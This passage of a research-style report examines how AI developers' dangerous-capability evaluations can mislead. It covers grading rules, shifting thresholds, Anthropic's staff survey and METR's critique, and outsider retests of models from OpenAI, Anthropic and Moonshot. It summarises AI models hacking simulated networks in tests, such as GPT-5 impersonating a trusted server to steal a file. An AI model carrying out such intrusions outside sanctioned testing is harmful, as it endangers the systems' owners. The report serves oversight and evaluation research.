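An average can also hide a weakness. On shorter challenges from Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% at simulated network attacks, 91% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 56% at evading detection. Their unweighted average is about 82%, which makes the model look more dangerous than it may be against a company that watches its network closely.

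### Mistakes in the grading

A score also depends on what the grader gives credit for. In the GPT-4 trial, participants who missed an early step in one part of a task got no points for the later steps in that part. OpenAI reasoned that an early failure would prevent everything that followed. But as Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

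Suppose a task has eight steps, and participants without a model know only the first. With the model's help, they learn steps three through eight. They now know seven of the eight steps, but under this rule they still score one out of eight, and the trial shows no uplift. A real attacker stuck on one step could look for help with it. Scoring each step separately as well would show how close people came.

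Some tests include problems that cannot be solved, which lowers the highest possible score. If 20 out of 100 problems are impossible and a model solves 60, it scores 60%, although it has solved three quarters of the solvable problems. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, an older test of AI research skills, partly because a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

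Graders also make ordinary mistakes, and their effect depends on how often the model succeeds. If a grader wrongly rejects one success in five, a model that succeeds half the time scores 40%. If it wrongly accepts 2% of failures, a model that fails all of 1,000 runs gets about 20 successes. When a model rarely succeeds, false successes can outnumber real ones, so someone has to read the runs graded as successes.

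Reading only the successful runs biases the score downward. Reviewers who check the successes for cheating and lucky guesses will reclassify some of them as failures. Every correction lowers the score unless someone also checks the failures for correct answers that the grader rejected and for runs that ended because the software crashed.

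## Choosing the threshold and saying what a score means

Even an accurate score doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. The developer first has to describe the danger in words. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for example, OpenAI defines High biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The developer then picks a test to represent that description and decides what score would count as crossing the threshold. Either choice can change the verdict even if the score stays the same.

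### From a sentence to a number

Suppose 10 out of 100 novices produce a workable plan using only the internet, and 20 out of 100 do so with a model's help. A developer would call the model dangerous if it defined "meaningful help" as doubling the success rate, but not if it required a fivefold increase or required half of the novices to succeed.

A rule based on multiples also depends on how well the comparison group does without the model. If scores can't go above 100%, a fivefold improvement is possible only when that group scores 20% or less. In Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, the comparison group scored 25%, so the fivefold threshold was 125%. Giving the group more time or better sources would have raised the threshold further.

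The baseline for comparison can also shift with each release. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by 30% relative to the previous model. No single release comes close to doubling the rate, but after five releases it is 3.7 times what it was at the start. Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons avoids this problem by comparing a model with a world in which the best AI dates from 2023.

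The tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, show how loosely a score can be tied to a threshold. The table gives some of Anthropic's published results.

| Danger | Test | Score that would matter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Small AI research tasks | Below 0.6 rules the danger out | 0.61 |
| The same | Making a piece of machine-learning code run faster | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with an experimental scaffold |
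| The same | Survey of 16 staff | None set | 11 thought it unlikely within three months, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| Substantially helping a state's biological weapons programme | Experts write a protocol for making a difficult virus | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 |
| The same | Questions on creative biology | None set; biology PhDs scored 14% on some of them | 60% |
| Serious hacking | A public set of hacking challenges | Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold | About 100% |

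Anthropic concluded that the model had crossed neither the research threshold nor the biological one. There was no threshold for hacking, so no score on the hacking tests could have led to the conclusion that the model had crossed one. Anthropic did report that the model had saturated all its hacking tests and had shown abilities that the company had expected to see only later.

Several of these tests could rule out a danger but not confirm it. For example, a model that can't do small research tasks can't replace a researcher, but passing them doesn't show that it could. Using such tests is sensible, but once a model passes, the developer needs other evidence and has to decide what that evidence would have to show.

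The scores also didn't match the levels of danger they were supposed to represent. Anthropic also tracked a lower level of autonomy, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. On the test for this lower level, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 problems, just short of the threshold of 22.5. Yet it passed most of the tests for the higher level. At least one set of tests probably didn't measure the intended ability well.

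### Scores without a stated limit

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that developers' test results mostly did not support their safety claims. The companies published scores that often looked high, declared their models safe enough, and usually didn't explain what result would have changed their minds.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It reported o3's results on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. By Stein-Perlman's account, o3 came close to saturating one and matched or beat human experts on the others. He thought these results, if anything, suggested that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI gave no reason to read them otherwise.

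METR made much the same point about o3 in its review of the gpt-oss study. But OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, so it may have known what would change its mind without giving outsiders any way to check whether it kept to those thresholds.

OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, had solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been sufficient.

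Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro safe because it did not yet "consistently or completely" get users through the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. Taken literally, that standard would let a model count as safe even if it reliably got users through nine bottlenecks out of ten. Stein-Perlman found results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Ho and Berg counted four closed-question tests and an open-ended one with human graders, so he may have overlooked something, but the count doesn't affect his complaint about the missing comparison. He accepted that the hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, though Google DeepMind set no limit there either. The scores themselves can also be uncertain, since the company recalculated its AI research result from 0.15 to 0.72.

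Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 but not on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it said was below its "thresholds of concern" for biological weapons. It mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones determined its conclusion. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 is safe, because a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

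Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd: the fivefold improvement in the uplift trial and the threshold for a set of bioweapons questions. "Absurd" may be too strong for the uplift trial, because its scores could perhaps exceed 100%, but readers couldn't tell what Sonnet 4 would have had to do to fail.

His most damaging example concerns LAB-Bench, the public test of laboratory research. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called this test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later released the Claude 4 models and reported that they scored below the test's threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgement.

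The best defence of high thresholds is that benchmarks overstate how much models help people in practice. The later laboratory trial supports this, since access to o3 and other models brought novices no clear benefit on the core tasks. So OpenAI may well have been right about o3. But if a developer believes that no quiz score would show that a model can meaningfully help a novice, it should write that down and stop presenting the quiz as a test of its threshold.

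By 2026 developers were giving more detail, but about different things. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons quite precisely. A model crosses it if it lets a team with millions of dollars do, from design to release, what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. Yet the policy includes no test for any of this, and Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below the threshold only "with some uncertainty". OpenAI publishes warning levels for particular tests, such as 80% on its hands-on biology questions, but leaves the tests out of its framework.

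### Moving a pass mark

The virology protocol test in the table had a different pass mark before 2026. Experts with PhDs write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders check them for 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic had earlier registered that an average below 4.5 failures (25%) would be an important sign of growing ability. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the figure to 1.8 (10%), which is harder for a model to reach.

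The change didn't alter the verdict on any model tested so far. Experts using Opus 4 averaged 8.4 failures, those using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, and those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. But it changed how close the models seemed to the pass mark. Opus 4.5 was about one failure away from the old mark and is nearly four away from the new one.

A simple calculation supports Anthropic's reasoning. If each of the 18 points independently has a 25% chance of going wrong, only about 0.6% of protocols will have no critical failure. If the chance is 10%, about 15% will have none. The old pass mark would therefore have flagged protocols that almost never worked as written. But mistakes probably cluster, with a few participants writing nearly flawless protocols while the average remains poor. An attacker could also correct a mistake after an experiment fails.

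The experts had two days with Opus 4, three with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5. Failures fell as the time increased, so much of the difference between the models may come from the extra days. A shorter trial of this kind makes a model look safer, and the right length depends on how long a real weapons team would be willing to work.

Anthropic gave up fixed tests more generally in October 2024. Its first policy had named evaluations in advance, while the revised one required the company to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or prove stricter than the danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve every change. These are real problems, but no single result now compels the company to reach a particular verdict, and outsiders will find it much harder to dispute its judgement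 of the whole body of evidence than to point to a failed test.

### The survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's automated AI research tests were mostly saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold. The main question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic did not decide in advance what result would rule the danger out, but it broadly expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers from most parts of the company.

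Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the last five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Some, for instance, had doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It said in its summary that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

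METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The Risk Report, from February 2026, used the survey to argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR had access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material, and graded each of its objections. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and a "minor" one is very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

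| METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "under 50%" | Significant |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
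| The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" (original review only) | Significant |
| Anthropic left out that the scaffold improvements were to be "modest" (original review only) | Minor |

The most obvious problem is that "unlikely" covered too wide a range. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, all would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance is alarming for a danger this serious. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

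The small sample makes even the first round of answers hard to interpret. If the 16 were a random sample, five positive answers would be compatible with anything from about 11% to 59% of technical staff holding that view. Anthropic had also broadened its survey, which previously concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, to include people from general research channels and infrastructure teams. Anthropic noted that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well.

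The survey had "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the next level of safeguards, in its title, and staff read in its opening line that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this might lead people to understate the model's abilities.

The follow-up conversations could introduce bias even if nobody applied pressure. Some of the eleven people who said "unlikely" may also have misread the question. If a quarter of them had, talking to all 16 would have turned up about three more mistakes, and some of those people might have changed their answer to "likely". Anthropic contacted only the other five, so corrections could go in only one direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

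One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. But METR objected to counting the missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not answer.

METR's doubts about self-assessment come from its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work, but METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects that its staff had the earlier trials in mind. If people usually overestimate AI, the eleven "unlikely" answers are more reassuring. But staff also had to predict how much three months of better tools would add to a model that some of them had barely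 used, which is a different and harder judgement.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the Risk Report's evidence inadequate to show this. Without other evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It also gave some weight to unpublished information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes.

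Much of this evidence could not have supported Anthropic's decision in February to release the model, because the review began in March and METR sent its final versions to the company on 27 April. Anthropic did have evidence besides the survey. Its staff had found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic described that work in two or three sentences, and a fuller account would probably have been more convincing than the survey.

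*Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card from the time of the release, agreed with the forecaster Peter Wildeford that Anthropic's justification was flimsy, but held that the release would probably have been acceptable after proper testing.

Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review but did not oppose it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report on the missing answer and the word "modest", so it removed those two objections from its updated review. It kept the other objections because correcting a summary can't repair a survey that has already taken place. Anthropic had been fairly open about the weakness of its case from the start, calling it "more tenuous than for any previous model" in the system card and saying it was highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

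### Rewriting the research threshold

Later that same month, Anthropic replaced its policy, and with it the threshold based on an entry-level researcher, which gave way to a much higher one. Anthropic says that under the version in force since July, the threshold is met if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. So when Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers, it was answering a different question from the one in the survey.

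The old threshold mainly obliged Anthropic to explain how it kept risks from models with misaligned goals acceptably low. Anthropic published a report doing this for Opus 4.6 without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold, and its current policy requires regular reports on the same risk. These facts weaken the suspicion that Anthropic moved the threshold because a model was about to reach it, although Karnofsky's account of the pressure under the old policy makes that suspicion more plausible. The rewrite did remove an earlier warning level, and Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

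Anthropic had to revise the new wording twice within five months. In April, it explained that readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when the company had meant doubling the growth of AI's overall capabilities. It called the edit a clarification.

The two readings differ greatly. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%, or a doubling. On the productivity reading, at least half of those surveyed gave estimates that, if correct, would put the model at or above the threshold.

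Anthropic illustrates its intended reading with an example. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. If AI makes algorithms improve twice as fast while computing power grows as before, algorithms improve ninefold and computing power threefold, for a total gain of 27. That is a year and a half of normal progress in one year, which is short of the threshold. To reach 81 if computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, or three years' worth in one.

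The July revision also clarified how the threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI tools kept it at the usual speed, then AI doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met in that case, because the threshold is meant to detect a self-reinforcing process, and a steady pace may simply continue. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is coherent, but it means AI could account for half the progress in AI without meeting the threshold.

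In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company, in an amended prospectus, based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. But someone who read only the system card would not have learned that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

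METR had raised a similar possibility five days before the announcement, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A developer can also keep a threshold the same but change what happens when a model reaches it. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the February rewrite replaced this all-or-nothing trigger with more flexible responses. The change weakened the policy, but it may also have made the company more honest about whether a model has met a threshold, because saying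 so now has less serious consequences. The November announcement is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

Developers sometimes add safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show convincingly that the model was below the biological threshold. Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a model in the same family as o3 that could browse the web and run programs. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

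These ratings reverse the burden of proof. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is over a threshold. It will release the model without safeguards if its rule is to add them only when the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold, but it will add them if its rule is to do so unless it can show the chance is below 5%. Readers therefore need to know which rule the developer applied, as well as the scores.

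The rule can differ between releases by the same company. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High while describing its models as on the cusp of it. It then rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution. A month later, in August 2025, it released gpt-oss for download because its tests had not shown the model to reach High, even after extra training in biology. ChatGPT agent did have more tools, and even the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly did worse than o3 on OpenAI's main biology tests. But a High rating also had different consequences for the two releases. OpenAI could add safeguards to ChatGPT agent and launch it anyway, whereas users could train the safeguards out of gpt-oss, so a precautionary High rating would probably have meant not releasing it at all.

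Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 also did not prevent its release. Both companies' decisions are good evidence that developers will sometimes accept extra burdens on uncertain evidence, but weaker evidence that they would give up a release for the same reason. OpenAI's August 2026 pause on some internal Astra work is a better example of a developer accepting a delay, though the company released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

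## Cases in which outsiders examined the same model

Any of these choices can hide an ability. The best evidence of how much they distort real results comes from cases in which someone else tested the same model or re-examined the developer's evidence. In each case it helps to ask what the outsider did differently, how much the result changed, and whether that changed the conclusion about how dangerous the model is. Even a big change in the score may not change that conclusion, as Project Zero's Naptime experiment showed.

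### GPT-5's hacking ability

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two kinds of hacking test that OpenAI ran on the main reasoning version. One used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, from high-school to professional level. The model had a Linux computer with standard hacking tools and made 16 attempts at each challenge. From these, OpenAI calculated pass@12, the chance of solving a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. GPT-5 did about as well as o3, the model it replaced.

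In the other test, the model had to break into five simulated networks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-5 never succeeded without hints. A smaller version, GPT-5 mini, broke into one of the easier networks in two of its 30 attempts, which gives a pass@1 of 7% and a pass@12 of 65% by the usual formula. With hints, GPT-5 mini also became the first model to solve the hardest network.

OpenAI thought the small version did better because it typically worked for longer than the large one. If so, the large version may have failed partly because it stopped too early, which better prompts or a better scaffold might have corrected. OpenAI warned that its results were probably "lower bounds on model capability".

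The number of attempts also affected the results. ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, failed all 16 of its attempts at one network in July. When OpenAI repeated the test with 30 attempts, the agent succeeded once. A model with a one-in-30 chance of success on each attempt has about a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the July result was not good evidence that the agent was incapable of succeeding.

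OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below its High threshold for hacking. It had also asked Irregular (then named Pattern Labs) to test the model. Irregular used its own challenges, allowed the model 50 turns on each, and tried to get the best performance from it.

| Difficulty | Challenges solved by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 8 of 14 |
| Hard | 0 of 4 |

GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. In one, it had to steal a file from a computer that it couldn't attack directly. It searched a shared drive, found a key that let it impersonate a trusted server, and tricked the computer into sending the file.

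Irregular concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and could not automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. This conclusion relied heavily on the four hard challenges, and four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 53%. Irregular also wrote that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but didn't follow it, either because it doubted the approach would work or because it pursued something simpler. An attacker with a good scaffold might be able to fix that.

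A week after GPT-5's launch, the security company XBOW published results that seemed to contradict earlier findings. XBOW sells an AI agent that breaks into clients' systems to find flaws before criminals do. The agent has tools designed for language models, sub-agents that specialize in different kinds of flaw, and a coordinator that selects where to look. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) compared this agent running on GPT-5 with the same agent running on a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models.

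| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other agent's discoveries that it also found in one run | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to build an attack | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms when looking for one type of flaw | 18% | None |

XBOW also ran both agents on live systems, and the GPT-5 agent broke into nearly twice as many in the same time. The "doubling" in the title fits that result better than it fits the benchmark score, which rose by less than half.

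XBOW changed the model but kept the same scaffold, so its experiment didn't measure how much the scaffold added. That would have required running GPT-5 on the same targets with and without XBOW's agent. The results do suggest that a new model can look like a minor improvement in one scaffold and a major one in another. OpenAI saw hardly any difference between GPT-5 and o3, while XBOW, which had gained little from o3, found GPT-5 far better than anything it had used before. Developers often reason that a new model is safe because it is no better than the last one, and they should check that comparison in more than one scaffold.

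There is good reason to be careful with XBOW's figures, because the company was advertising its product, its benchmark is private, and the test on live systems was very short. XBOW also didn't apply OpenAI's threshold, and de Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment. XBOW's agent had already broken into live systems with older models, so doing the same with GPT-5 doesn't by itself put GPT-5 over the threshold. But Irregular had concluded that GPT-5 did not enable people to find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with XBOW's results unless most of the flaws were minor or the results were mostly due to the agent rather than GPT-5.

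Outsiders largely agreed with OpenAI about GPT-5's other dangers. METR spent three weeks on the model and tentatively concluded that it was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. OpenAI had also placed the model below its High threshold for self-improvement. SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable as o3 in biology, where OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High.

SecureBio's results also show that testing a helpful-only model alone can underestimate what the ordinary version knows. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the ordinary version of GPT-5 scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version scored 42.9%. Refusals were rare or absent on SecureBio's tests.

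### Two scores for the same AI research tasks

RE-Bench is METR's collection of research engineering problems that take human experts several hours. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the starting solution it was given, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on modified versions of four of these problems, and the model scored an average of 0.24. According to an outside comparison, the previous model, Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21 on the same four problems in Anthropic's runs and 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic gave an average only for the newer model, but it described the improvement over the older one as very mild, which is consistent with the 0.21 figure. If these figures are right, changing the tester made about ten times as much difference to the score as changing the model.

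Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in its internal infrastructure. It said it hoped to reduce those differences but didn't describe them. METR may have had better prompts or faster hardware, or Anthropic's modifications may have made the problems harder.

Different scoring could also produce a gap this large. If a model scores 0.70 on one attempt in five and 0.09 on the rest, its average is 0.21, but a tester who keeps the best of five attempts will get about 0.50 on average. METR has used this kind of scoring elsewhere, including in one of the two tests in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025).

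METR's higher score probably wouldn't have changed Anthropic's conclusion. Even 0.51 is only halfway to an expert's solution, and Anthropic had not set a threshold for RE-Bench. Anthropic ruled out the danger mainly with a set of 42 software problems, of which Sonnet 3.7 solved 23%, below the 50% threshold.

The discrepancy still matters because whatever lowered Anthropic's RE-Bench score might also have affected its other tests. METR's score was about 2.4 times Anthropic's. If the software test had understated the model's ability by the same factor, the true score would have been about 56%, and Anthropic could not have used that test to rule out the danger. There is no evidence that this happened. But on another of Anthropic's tests, the model passed 4 out of 30 attempts, close to the 6 needed to reach the threshold.

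### Whether Anthropic exaggerated Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can also be accused of overstating what a model can do. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

In tests on AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. A difference of one success in ten attempts can't show which model is better. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. These results soon gave sceptics some support, since Anthropic had estimated that rivals would need six to 18 months to catch up.

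Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement to two of the problems covered earlier:

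- **Different versions of the model.** Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. AISI later ran the stronger version on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model had failed all ten.
- **Saturated tests.** Both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them. The gap became visible on newer and harder ones.

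In this case, some of the outsiders' comparisons made the model look weaker than it was, and Anthropic's description was closer to the truth. Epoch AI's support for that description is less independent than it may seem, because Epoch AI didn't test the models itself and several of the scores in its index came from the developers, including Anthropic.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organizations with access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model.

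A test on curl, a very widely used and heavily audited program, was closer to a controlled test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI tools on the same code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools at finding problems. Results from this one program can't establish whether it is better, because there may have been few flaws left to find.

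Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them. It thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. It still expected successful attacks to increase if the model became widely available and people didn't fix flaws much faster. Anthropic may have overstated the model's advantage in finding flaws, but the review gave no reason to think that restricting the model had been a mistake.

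### A network with no planted way in

Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. This time, an outsider's results supported the developer's own finding that its model was dangerous.

After Mythos Preview first beat The Last Ones, AISI built Zero Energy, one of a series of harder networks on which it consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and its designers had put in a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no such route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every run they completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI described the results as a sign of rapid advance since April.

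The formula for repeated failures also applies to repeated successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, which puts its success rate on this network at 78% or higher with 95% confidence, so luck doesn't explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that Zero Energy was hard enough to distinguish between models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

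The test may have been too easy, because nobody was defending the network while the model attacked and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI had disabled the safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

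Zero Energy covers only part of the definition of Critical, because it tests one network and the definition involves many hardened real-world systems. But OpenAI had separately reported that Astra found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems without human help. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that Astra meets the definition than either is alone.

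Irregular, working with OpenAI, also found a sharp rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had earlier published a result of 19 of 197 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so either the set of challenges or the conditions had changed. Comparisons between the two models should therefore use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol result, 34 of 226.

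AISI published its results in December, about three months after GPT-6 Astra came out, so they did not influence the original decision to release it, but they did matter to defenders. Constantin reported that the National Cyber Security Centre said organizations must reassess their resilience now.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Some developers publish so little about their models that the main evidence comes from outsiders' tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government body that runs such tests.

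CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for making the model downloadable.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
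| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32 steps of The Last Ones | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3's zero out of 41, in the second row, is much more informative than GPT-5's zero out of four. Forty-one failures are compatible with a success rate of at most 7%, while the best models succeed about half the time. This is good evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind them at building complete attacks on a modern browser engine, at least under those test conditions.

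Kimi K3 took over the whole of The Last Ones in 1 of its 10 attempts. Three months earlier, only Mythos Preview had managed this. If the evaluators had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of seeing no success and might have reported that the model couldn't do it.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This made a 10% success rate more worrying than it would be for a model on a company's servers, because anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3 and repeat the attack as often as they could afford. However, The Last Ones was an easy target.

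Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a pattern similar to CAISI's findings. Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable on long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but it had no verified successes on FrontierCyber. The agreement is useful because CAISI's job includes assessing the state of international AI competition, which gives it a reason to emphasize any American lead.

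CAISI had earlier compared DeepSeek V3.1 with American models and found that the best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. In November 2025, CAISI reached a similar overall conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking, calling it the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American models. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 without DeepSeek's help, using a copy hosted by a third party, and found no significant evidence that the model's autonomous abilities went beyond those of existing models.

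None of these tests can show whether a developer understated a danger, because the evaluators compared the models with rival models rather than with the developer's own results. A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous. By December the leaders included a model rated Critical, so trailing the best American model was much less reassuring than it had been in 2025.

### The cases compared

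| Model | What the outsider did | Difference in the result | Difference in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Project Zero reran Meta's test with reasoning, tools and up to 20 attempts | From near zero to a perfect score on one part | None: little practical threat |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | METR ran the same four research problems under different conditions | 0.51, against 0.21 for Anthropic | Probably none |
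| GPT-5, hacking | Irregular used its own challenges | Clearer improvement over o3 than OpenAI found | None |
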